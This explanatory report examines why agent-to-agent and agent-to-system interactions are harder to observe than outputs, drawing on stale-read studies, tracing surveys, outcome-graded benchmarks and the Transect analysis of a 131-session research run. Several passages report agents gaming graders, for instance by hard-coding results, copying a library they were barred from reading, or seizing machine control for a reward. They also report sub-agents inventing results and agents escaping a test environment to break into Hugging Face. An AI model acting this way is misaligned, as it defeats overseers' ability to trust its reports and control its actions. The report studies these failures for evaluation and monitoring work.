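# Why interactions between AI agents, and between agents and other systems, are harder to observe than model outputs

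## What observing an interaction means

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. It may search the web, edit files, run programs, query databases or hand part of the work to other agents. Agents have quickly become common at work. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. People who rely on an agent need to know what it produced, and they can usually find out by reading the text or testing the code. They may also need to know what passed between the agent and other agents or systems along the way, which is harder to see.

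### A wrong price quote

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for a quote on 50 office chairs. The agent is an orchestrator, so it splits the job between two sub-agents. One looks up the supplier's current price and writes it to a shared file. The other reads the file and drafts the quote. But the drafting agent reads the file a minute too early and uses last month's price, $80 a chair. The pricing agent then overwrites that price with the current one, $95. The manager receives a quote for $4,000, which is the correct total for the old price, but the quote should have been $4,750.

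Neither model accessed the file directly. A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, runs its tools, manages its memory and records what it does. To get the price, the drafting agent's model wrote a tool call, a structured request to read the file. The harness carried out the request and put the result into the model's context, the text from which the model works. In *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, tool calls are the only way an agent can see or change that data. A value stays in the context as the agent first read it, and the agent keeps treating it as true until the harness triggers a new read or notifies the agent of the change.

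The harness also keeps a transcript. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines this as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Most benchmarks use outcome grading, which scores the final answer or the end state. This would catch the wrong chair price only if the grader already knew the right one.

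The write to the price file and the read from it are both interactions. An interaction is any exchange in which an agent affects another agent or a system, or is affected by one. Observability is how well someone can work out from the available records what a system did and why. It applies to outputs as well as interactions. Google Cloud's guidance to developers, for example, lists the quality of an agent's answers among the things to monitor, along with its tool calls and the data they exchange.

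Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) reproduced almost exactly this fault in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. They had an agent maintain the code of a small shop, and the agent read a configuration file that set free shipping for orders of 100 or more. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When they asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent said no.

Let *o* be what an agent got when it read a resource *R* at some earlier step. Under their definition, *o* is stale at a later step *j* if it is still in the agent's context and *o* ≠ read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*), where read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*) is what the agent would get by reading *R* again at step *j*. The agent's transcript contains *o* but not read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*), which depends on the file as it stood at step *j*. Nobody can therefore establish that a read was stale from the drafting agent's transcript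 alone, however complete.

Liu and colleagues built 40 question-answering tasks to measure how often models recover from stale reads. In each task, they planted a false fact in a document, let the agent read it, and restored the true version before the agent answered. Without help, GLM 5.2 got 15 of the 40 right, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24. With no planted facts, all three got 40. Telling the models that the file had changed raised the scores only to 23, 26 and 31. With planted facts, all three reached 40 only when the researchers' own software either updated the old text or withdrew it and forced a new read. The researchers designed the tasks to make stale reads matter, and the agents had no command line to check the file themselves, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often stale reads cause errors in practice.

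A harness can catch such faults if it tracks versions. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) proposes a design in which every file has a version number and the system logs which version each agent saw. The system can then distinguish a direct conflict, where another agent has changed the file an agent is about to write, from a stale dependency, where another agent has changed a different file that the agent read earlier. The chair quote has a stale dependency but no conflict, so a check for clashing writes would pass it. Common tools lack even that check. According to *S-Bus* (2026), three popular multi-agent frameworks (LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI) have no rules on which agent owns shared data. When four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time under a last-write-wins rule, some writes vanished without warning in 20 of 20 trials.

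### Who holds the other half of the record

Two agents interacted through the price file, though neither addressed the other. Agents also send each other direct messages, and an orchestrator delegates by writing instructions to a sub-agent and reading its report. Other interactions are between agents and systems that are not agents, such as databases, websites and package registries (online services from which programs download software libraries).

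The available records depend on the type of interaction. When two agents belonging to one company exchange messages, the company can keep both transcripts. When an agent downloads a package from a public registry, the registry's operator holds the other half of the record in its server logs. When two agents interact through a shared file, the company may hold both transcripts, but each records the interaction only as a file path and may not mention the other agent.

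For now, agents probably interact with other systems more often than with each other. In April 2026, 69% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey worked with a single agent, 17% with several specialised agents, and 16% with agents that overlap or coordinate. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that 92.5% of the deployed agents in their survey served people and the rest served other software. Their data end in November 2025, and practice has changed since.

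### Recorded, linked, read, acted on

Observing an interaction makes a difference only if four things happen. Some component records the interaction, and a person or program links that record to the records of related events. A person or monitoring program then reads the linked records, and someone acts on them while acting can still help.

The quote itself easily passes all four. The harness saves the quote because it has to show it to the manager. There is little to link, since the answer is one text directly below the request. The manager reads the quote because they asked for it, and they can send it back.

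The price file case is worse at every step. The pricing agent's transcript contains a write and the drafting agent's contains a read, but an ordinary file system keeps only the latest contents, so the old price may survive only in the drafting agent's transcript. To link the write and the read, an investigator has to notice that both transcripts name the same file, order the two events by their timestamps, and work out which version the draft relied on. The orchestrator's instructions, in a third transcript, show whether it told the drafting agent to wait. Nobody has a reason to investigate, because no tool call failed and the quote looks fine. Even if somebody did, it would be unclear who should fix the problem. The manager is responsible for the quote, but the harness's developer and whoever maintains the price file are also involved in the exchange.

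### How many organisations trace their agents

If the chair quote is typical, we should expect organisations to see interactions later and less completely than they see outputs. Surveys can roughly test this, but most come from companies that sell monitoring or security tools. Such companies can profit from saying either that everyone already monitors their agents or that hardly anyone does it properly.

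The claim that interactions are harder to observe than outputs is weak if observing only means recording. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 respondents in November and December 2025. It found that 89% of organisations had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. A trace is the linked record of one task, made up of timed operations called spans. Only 52.4% ran evaluations on prepared test sets, and 37.3% evaluated agents in live use, so more organisations record what their agents do than systematically test the results. LangChain sells a product for both tracing and evaluation, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology.

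Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) found lower adoption. Of more than 1,300 people who work in observability, 14% used it for production applications built on language models, up from 5% a year earlier, and 29% said it was not on their radar. Grafana Labs also sells monitoring software. Both surveys can be right, because LangChain's attracted people who build agents, while Grafana Labs asked people who monitor all kinds of software, many of whom may have had no such application to monitor. Grafana Labs said the adoption figure was probably the least reliable in its survey because practice was changing so fast.

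Companies lag in linking records of agent activity. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 45% of respondents had end-to-end tracing of agent sessions, but only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some. Strata, which sells identity-management software, commissioned the survey. TechIntelPro's *TrueFoundry* (2026) reports a similar drop in a survey by TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for companies' agent traffic. Of more than 200 enterprises with agents in production, half had step-by-step tracing, but 76% lacked unified logging across models and agents. Both sponsors gain from such a gap, but each survey compares answers from the same respondents, so the choice of respondents cannot easily explain the drop.

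Some of the causes are mundane, such as shared accounts and fragmented tools. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a survey in which 43% of organisations had agents acting under shared or generic service accounts, and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. A log entry from a shared account can show that the price file was opened, but not which agent opened it. Dynatrace (2026), another monitoring vendor, described engineers evaluating AI in one set of tools while operations teams monitor it in another.

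The people who build agents notice the effect. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026), from a company that sells observability for agents, reported on 260 engineers, architects and executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Among the engineers and architects, 47% said that their systems were easy to trace end to end when something went wrong. Their largest blind spot, named by 62%, was agent behaviour, which includes tool use and exchanges between agents.

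There is less evidence on reading, and most of it concerns outputs. A university-led study by Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed systems relied on people to check the agent's output, though it had answers for only 31 systems. None of these surveys reports what share of traces anyone opens. The closest figure comes from Sekuj's data, in which 52% of builders learned of faults through customer complaints, more than learned of them through any automated detection.

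Agent interactions are hard to observe partly because there is so much to read. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests agents, and its runs generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. The institute most often reports its results as average pass rates, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which argues for reading the transcripts too. In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ududec similarly complained that reports in the field show what agents accomplish but give little detail on how.

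Companies with agents in production have the same problem. Practitioners writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) concluded that nobody can review hundreds of sessions a day by hand. They have a program flag sessions with loops, high costs or tool errors, and people review what it flags. The chair quote involved no loop, unusual cost or error, so probably nobody would read its transcripts.

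Only scattered figures exist for the last step. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 38% of organisations required human approval when an agent exceeded its permitted scope, 24% logged the action, and only 11% blocked it automatically. A log entry alone completes only the first step. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, found that 35% of security leaders could not shut down a rogue agent after deployment. Sekuj found that, among builders who said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams were ready for, 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. At such a company, a monitor could detect the $80 price at once and the quote might still reach the customer.

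## Why agent benchmarks grade the end result

Before a company deploys an agent, it often checks how the agent's model scored on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic grader. Developers have good reasons for grading only the outcome, but this means an agent can get full marks for a run that anyone watching would have rejected.

### Tests, databases and flags

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether agents can repair software. The agent receives a bug report from a real Python project and edits the code, then the grader runs tests the agent has not seen. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular subset, a change passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that already passed. The grade does not depend on how the agent found the bug or what else it opened. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. According to Anthropic, leading models went from 40% to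 over 80% in about a year, and by January 2026 they were close to the ceiling.

In tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark, the agent does customer service for an airline or a shop. A second model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. Each task has a reference solution, a list of tool calls that would serve the customer correctly. When the conversation ends, the grader resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the result with the database the agent left behind, as Yangze Liu explains in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026). It also checks whether the agent told the customer any facts the task required.

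Leaving aside the check on what the agent said, the score is 1 if the database after the agent's run matches the database after the reference solution, and 0 otherwise. Only writes can change the database, as Cao, Driouich and Thomas explain in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). So two runs that make the same writes in the same order get the same score, whatever records they read. If a task's reference solution only reads, an agent passes the database check as long as it changes nothing, even if it does no work.

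Developers have since switched to tau2-bench, a successor that also compares final database states. Results from its 2.0 release appear on a separate tab from older results because the two sets are not comparable.

The newer *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests hacking skills. Agents receive a known flaw in a piece of software and must turn it into a working attack. The target system holds a flag, a secret string stored where the agent has no permission to read. Submitting the right string shows that the agent ran code with privileges it should not have had.

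### The case for grading outcomes

Grading the end result takes little work because a grader that runs tests or compares two databases doesn't have to process the logs of what the agent did. Those logs can be long. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The logs hold 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), an average of about 115,000 per run.

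Grading the end result takes little compute, so developers can also run each task many times, which they need to do because agents' behavior varies between runs. If an agent succeeds in 75% of runs, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. A company that wants a dependable customer-service agent cares about the second number, which developers can't estimate from one run per task. A program that compares two databases also gives the same verdict each time it runs on them, whereas a model that grades transcripts may give different verdicts on the same transcript.

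Outcomes are also easier to compare than transcripts. One agent might work through a web browser and another through direct database queries. Their transcripts would have little in common, but a grader could still compare the final state of the database.

Anthropic's main reason for grading the end result is fairness to the agent. According to its guide to evaluations, Anthropic found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. The guide describes the instinct to write such tests as common, but says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks. However, the "outcome-based checks" it suggests include a model that judges whether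 the agent's steps solved the problem safely, and that model would have to read the steps.

Outcome graders can also punish unexpected solutions. In one tau2-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but it failed the task. The same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were unclear, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After those problems were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, its score rose to 95%. Graders can accept wrong solutions too. *UTBoost* (2025), which Liu cites, found that SWE-bench's tests had passed incorrect code and that adding tests changed the rankings.

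Anthropic argues only against prescribing a fixed sequence of steps, which is one way of grading a path. It says its own staff do not take a score at face value until someone has looked into the evaluation and read some transcripts.

### Two refunds with the same score

Suppose a customer, Maria Lopez, asks a shop's agent to refund a $60 kettle. The agent handles the request in two separate test runs.

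| Run A | Run B | Change to the database |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies Maria Lopez's identity | Verifies Maria Lopez's identity | None |
| | Opens the record of Daniel Lopez, with his address and past orders | None |
| Opens Maria's order | Opens Maria's order | None |
| Refunds $60 | Refunds $60 | Adds a refund |
| Closes the request | Closes the request | Marks the request as resolved |

The final databases are identical, so both runs score 1. In Run B, the agent read a stranger's personal data, which a real shop might have to treat as a privacy breach. The harness recorded the lookup in the same transcript as the request, so the two are easy to link. But the grader never reads the transcript, so the score would be the same if the harness had recorded nothing.

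Anthropic's guide includes a sample grader for a refund task, meant to show the range of possible checks. It requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. It also checks the final state, limits the conversation to ten turns and has a model judge whether the agent was empathetic, clear and faithful to the refund policy. Run B could pass all of these checks if it ended with a confirmation, because the grader lists calls the agent must make, and the problem in Run B is an extra call.

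A different rule, that the agent may open only the records of the customer it has verified, would catch it. The agent could still do everything else in any order, so Anthropic's objection to fixed sequences does not apply. But the designer has to think of this rule in advance, along with a rule for every other way a run could go wrong without affecting the result.

The example is hypothetical. Cao and colleagues checked tau-bench runs by three models for account mix-ups and exposed personal data and found neither, though they found many other faults.

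### What the logs showed

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's shop and airline tasks, four times per task. They then had GPT-5 compare each transcript with the written policy and look for forbidden actions, false statements, claims of actions the agent had not taken, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one of these faults, depending on the model and type of task. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% when runs with faults no longer counted as successes, which moved it from second place to third, behind Kimi-K2-Thinking.

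The researchers read all 131 faulty airline successes and agreed with GPT-5's verdict in about 95% of cases. The headline figures cover more than dangerous behaviour, because a single fault of any severity disqualified a run. Many faults were in what the agent told the customer, such as a misstated refund rule. Actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's faults on the airline tasks and 24% of Mistral-Large-3's.

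*Willful Disobedience* (2026), a smaller study of tau2-bench, supports the same conclusion. It examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a perfect score. In 48 of them (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. The required procedures included asking for confirmation, checking the result of an action and using certain tools.

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search agents' logs for behaviour that the scores would not reveal, and found agents taking shortcuts. Their main figures come from 1,634 transcripts on three benchmarks, about 7.5% of all their runs. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents found the official answer online instead of working it out. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. Elsewhere,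 agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

A score of zero can leave out just as much. Kapoor and colleagues note that a web agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks the user's card details while attempting the task. In roughly 40% of the failed runs they analysed, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, so some of those zeros may be due more to the test than to the agent.

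When several agents work on a task, a single score summarizes even more activity. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, gave 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, to an orchestrator with two sub-agents. The orchestrator marked 98 of the system's answers as usable. The researchers checked 30 of these against the official answers and found that 12 were correct. In one run, the search agent reported no errors and the orchestrator returned a tidy answer, but the pages that the search agent had opened barely supported it. If such an answer is wrong, outcome grading gives it a zero, the same score as a run in which the orchestrator repeated one search until it ran out of steps.

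All of these studies rely on accurate logs. Liu examined the leaderboard's published records for tau-bench's airline tasks and found that the grading software had distorted them. On tasks involving the database, a general-purpose harness had scored 13 percentage points lower than one written for the benchmark. Tau-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. The grader had run in only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other harness, and the leaderboard had recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

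When Liu graded the missing runs, the general-purpose harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. In 23 of those runs, the agent had made the database change its task required but had received a zero. Most of the gain, however, came from read-only tasks, which an agent can pass just by leaving the database unchanged. The corrected score is fairer to the harness, but the grading rule still has this weakness.

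Liu also found that 68% of 2,334 records listed actions by the grader as if the agent had taken them. When the grader replayed the reference solution, the software added those steps to the agent's list. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list showed the complete correct solution, so someone trying to see how the agent worked would have been reading the reference solution instead.

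The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and posted warnings in October 2026, but the archived records remain unchanged. Liu proposes labelling every recorded action with who took it, and publishing the share of runs that the grader actually graded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a log should include what the grader received, the criteria it applied and its decision.

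### When the score becomes a reward

Developers use automatic graders to train agents as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training reinforces every step of a successful run. If Run B had been part of training, opening Daniel Lopez's record would have been reinforced as much as paying Maria's refund.

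In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes real cases in which agents were rewarded for the end result. During earlier training, one agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but was not supposed to read. It gained access to the original and copied it into its answer. The answer was correct, so the agent received a reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded.

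After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run. The rewards had shown no sign of a problem.

Outcome grading is hard to give up partly because training needs so many scores. OpenAI's review covered millions of runs, far more than people could read, and outcome grading takes little work, which matters even more at that scale than in a benchmark. It is also hard to decide what a stricter grader should punish, because, as OpenAI notes, finding hidden shortcuts can be what a developer wants from an intelligent agent. This is the same as Anthropic's argument about unforeseen solutions, but the stakes are higher in training, where a reward that overlooks a bad route makes the agent more likely to take it again. In a benchmark, overlooking that route only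 produces one misleading score.

### ExploitGym with and without a reader

ExploitGym checks how an agent attacked as well as whether it succeeded. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs (520 tasks), the Linux kernel (193) and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser (185). The agent receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and is supposed to exploit that flaw. But real software often has several flaws, and the flag is the same whichever one the agent uses. Wang and colleagues therefore count a captured flag as a success only if the attack used the intended flaw. A judge, which is also an AI agent, decides this by reading the full transcript.

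The judge lowered the scores substantially. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted, so 43% of its flags came from something other than the assigned task. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. The judge also reversed the order of two weaker models. GLM-5.1 captured 11 flags and Claude Opus 4.7 captured 9, but GLM-5.1 had only 4 successes while Opus 4.7 had 7.

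The judges also seem reliable. Wang and colleagues had experts label 58 runs by hand. The verdicts of a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the experts' labels on all 58, and those of one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. The two judges then agreed on 294 of 313 further verdicts, and people settled the other 19. A benchmark can therefore grade the steps an agent takes without requiring a particular sequence, at least for a narrow question about a few hundred runs.

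OpenAI used ExploitGym in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and a correct flag would have been enough. If so, the agents expected closer scrutiny of their transcripts than the scoring involved.

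Many of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were never solved in its runs, despite many attempts. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets, or at least 269 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. If both figures are right, OpenAI's models must have been credited with solving some of those impossible tasks. They could have gotten the flag another way, with no judge to reject it.

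An unsolved task scores zero whether the task was impossible, the agent gave up early or the agent spent days on something else. The difference mattered in this case because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the tests were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Anthropic's guide advises developers to check a task's instructions and grader when a capable model fails it in every one of many attempts, because the task is usually broken. Checking these 198 tasks would have meant reading failed runs. Even the full version of ExploitGym does not do that, because its judge reads a transcript only after the agent has captured a flag.

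## One research run with 131 agent sessions and what its logs leave out

ExploitGym's judge reads one agent's transcript to answer one question. When many agents share a job, a reader also needs to know what each agent gave to which others, and no single transcript shows this. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried to recover those exchanges from the logs of one large run. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, which makes software for analysing transcripts. Their open-source tool is also called Transect.

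### An agent's attempt at a research paper

The run comes from a project to test whether agents can do open-ended research, which is hard to grade automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation, which uses a good paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote it state its main question without hinting at promising approaches, and an agent spends six days trying to answer it. The researchers then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question. But the graders know that an AI wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach.

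Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers. For each, the agent had $3,000 to spend on model calls, further credits for experiments, a virtual machine and web access. The original authors rejected both resulting papers.

Pilditch and colleagues analysed an attempt at one of the two questions, which concerned models such as TabPFN. These models classify the rows of a table from labelled examples, without further training, and their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm only when such a change harms accuracy, without access to the correct labels for the new data. It then had to write a paper about the detector.

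The agent ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The orchestrator made 554 tool calls and deployed sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from a human operator, who helped with practical problems such as permissions but did not direct the research. The harness compacted the orchestrator's context eight times, shortening older material to make room. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work, so someone who read only the orchestrator's transcript would miss most of what happened.

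The run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed may not have been one of the graded runs. They report that it used Claude Opus 4.7 and produced a paper with 46 references, whereas Kirgis and colleagues report that the graded agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and that its TabPFN paper had 36.

### The observability envelope

Pilditch and colleagues use the term "observability envelope" for what an evaluator can reliably see or infer from an evaluation. It covers what the agent can do, how dependably it does it, where it fails and how it tends to behave. The envelope depends on the transcript, the harness, the method of analysis and the people interpreting the evidence, so two teams with the same transcript could have different envelopes.

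The researchers argue that four pressures are narrowing the envelope, and the shadow evaluations illustrate each one. One is within-run opacity, which means one can learn little from a final score about abandoned strategies, recoveries or attempts to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases of sub-agents inventing or misrepresenting results. The orchestrator, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five, and none reached the final drafts. A grader who saw only the finished papers would not know about them.

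Human attention is also a bottleneck, because transcripts are getting longer and new models arrive more often, while experts have no more time to read. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same project, Kapoor and Narayanan write that their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs.

Long runs are also expensive, so evaluators can afford few repetitions, and the results have too little statistical power. Kirgis and colleagues based their findings on five runs, two of them pilots.

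The last pressure is setup attribution uncertainty, the difficulty of telling whether the model or the software around it produced a result. During the graded TabPFN run, a bug in OpenClaw forced 14 session resets, and the agent lost its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues could assess the effect only because they knew about the resets. They doubt that it mattered much, because the other graded run had only five resets and failed in similar ways.

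Using several agents makes all four problems worse. Agents working in parallel produce more text in the same time, and their exchanges through shared files are hard to follow. If each run uses more computing power, a fixed budget covers fewer repetitions. The orchestrator's choices about delegation add another possible explanation for any result.

### Matching reads to earlier writes

To follow work from one agent to another, Pilditch and colleagues added a program to Transect that traces the use of shared files. It works from recorded events and does not call a language model. In outline, the analysis has four steps:

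1. Collect the file reads and writes in the logs, with the session, the file path and the position of each event.
2. For each read, look for earlier writes to the same path by a different session.
3. Save each match as an access record that identifies the writer, the reader, the file and the type of evidence.
4. Assign the exchange a likely purpose, using fixed rules or a language model.

Suppose session *w* writes to path *p* at position *i* in the logs, and session *r* reads *p* at position *j*. The two events match if *w* ≠ *r* and *i* < *j*. If *w* wrote to the file several times before the read, the link in the researchers' chart starts at the latest of those writes.

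This produced 922 access records across 131 sessions. A session is any separately logged conversation or task, so the 131 include sub-agents as well as jobs started by the harness's scheduler, its main context and its Telegram chat. In 346 of the records, one sub-agent read a file that another had written. The other 576 involved at least one session that wasn't a sub-agent.

The records show where the agents' work overlapped. Two-thirds of them (614) concern the folder that held the manuscript, its reviews and related files, including 102 for the draft of the experiments section. One breakdown puts the total at 14.5 million tokens, with 10.7 million used for reviewing and writing the manuscript and about 22,000 for coming up with solutions. A language model sorted the work into these activities and gave each of the orchestrator's outputs one main label, so it may have missed ideas that came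 up during other work. Even so, nobody could have learned from the manuscript how the effort was divided.

The matching rule would miss the fault in the chair quote from the first section. The new price was written after the read, so *i* < *j* is false and the program would create no record linking the two events. The program looks only for information that could have reached the reader. A reviewer would also have to search for writes that came soon after a read.

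Such a search would need reliable times for events. The researchers' chart of shared files lists events in the order they appear in the logs, but doesn't show how much time passed between them. Positions on Transect's main timeline are not enough to establish the exact order of events across agents or whether two agents were working at the same time.

### What the harness and the parser missed

The purpose of 558 of the 922 exchanges (61%) remained unclear. Pilditch and colleagues identify several gaps they could close to capture more exchanges or check the inferred purposes. Some are in the parser, which extracts events from the logs, and others are in what the harness recorded.

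| Missing information | Source of the gap | What a reviewer cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Some shell commands | Parser | Whether an agent read or changed a file from the command line |
| Direct messages | Parser | Whether agents exchanged information without using a file |
| Content returned by reads | Harness | What text the reader received |
| File versions | Harness | Which draft the reader saw |
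| Sub-agents' return payloads | Harness | What results a sub-agent handed back |

The gaps in the parser are easier to fix, because a better parser could extract the missing events from existing logs. In terms of the four steps, the harness recorded these interactions but the software did not link them. No parser could recover the contents of a draft that the harness never saved. Some of this material may survive in the raw model calls, which Kirgis and colleagues reviewed for their runs, because these calls would normally include whatever a file read returned.

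*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes where a system logs from what it logs. OpenClaw logged file reads in the right place but recorded too little, keeping the file's path but not its contents. The path shows that a session opened the experiments draft. Other sessions may have rewritten the draft many times by then, and the final manuscript contains only the last version. No record preserves the version that the session read, so it is an unlogged intermediate state.

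An agent's logs and final state can omit a large share of its actions. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, had agents work through simulated office tickets while a separate ledger counted every action that changed something or sent data out. One agent had a batch tool that runs many operations as a single script. It sent 86% of its 1,283 actions through the tool, and the ordinary logs showed each script as one call. In another experiment, about 40% of actions left nothing in the final state because the agents later overwrote or undid them. Theodoro deliberately included tickets that corrected or deleted earlier work, so the share may be lower in ordinary use, although ordinary tasks such as writing a paper also involve a lot of overwriting.

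Theodoro also tested capture-recapture, a method better known for counting animals, as a way to estimate how many actions are missing from every log. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. If the two logs miss actions independently, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the logs contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

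In the main test, the 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and if they all count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%. The method also needed a record of the final state. When it used only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. In earlier tests with simulated losses, the method became unreliable when a batch tool's actions had no separate entries, and nothing in the output showed the problem. From a correct estimate, a reviewer could learn that eight actions are missing, but not what a draft contained when a sub-agent opened it.

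More complete logs might still leave many of the 558 purposes unclear. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a trace can record every edit to a set of files without showing why a shared file was within the scope of the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that an agent's intentions often appear in its written reasoning before they show in its actions, so that reasoning may help, but an agent may also open a file without writing down why.

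### Opening a file and using it

In one exchange that Pilditch and colleagues describe in detail, a sub-agent was told to fix five major and four minor problems with the manuscript's presentation, then rebuild the manuscript. It opened the third review of the paper, which another session had written. Someone reading the transcripts can connect the review, the instructions and the sub-agent's opening of the review.

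The logs do not show that the sub-agent used the review. The read may have returned only part of the file, or the sub-agent may have ignored the text. If its instructions already described the nine problems, it could have fixed them all without learning anything from the file. The researchers add the warning "Access does not establish uptake" to their chart.

The next step would be to compare the manuscript before and after the sub-agent's edits to see which of the nine problems it fixed, but the harness did not keep those versions. A matching edit would be good evidence that the review prompted it, but not proof, because the sub-agent might have noticed the same problem itself. A better test would be to rerun the sub-agent several times from the same point without the review and see whether its edits changed.

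*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, software that traces how content enters an agent's context and moves through tool calls and stored memory. When the agent later takes an action of interest, NeuroTaint checks whether the content reappears in it. It separately checks whether the content influenced the agent's decision to act, which can happen even when the agent copies none of the words.

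On a benchmark of 400 scenarios from the same project, 92.1% of the connections NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its combined accuracy score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an existing method. Detecting influence after the fact therefore seems feasible, at least where the designers know the right answer. But NeuroTaint has to follow the content itself, and the logs of the TabPFN run often contain only the path. Knowing that a review influenced an edit would also not show which agent was to blame for a bad paper. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for that question.

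### Five passes by one judge

Of the 364 exchanges that received a purpose label, fixed rules labelled 150 and a language model labelled 214. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, which Pilditch and colleagues say also powered the agent. It labelled each of the 214 exchanges five times and gave the same label every time for 166 of them (78%). These included the review that the sub-agent opened, which was labelled "responding to assessment" all five times.

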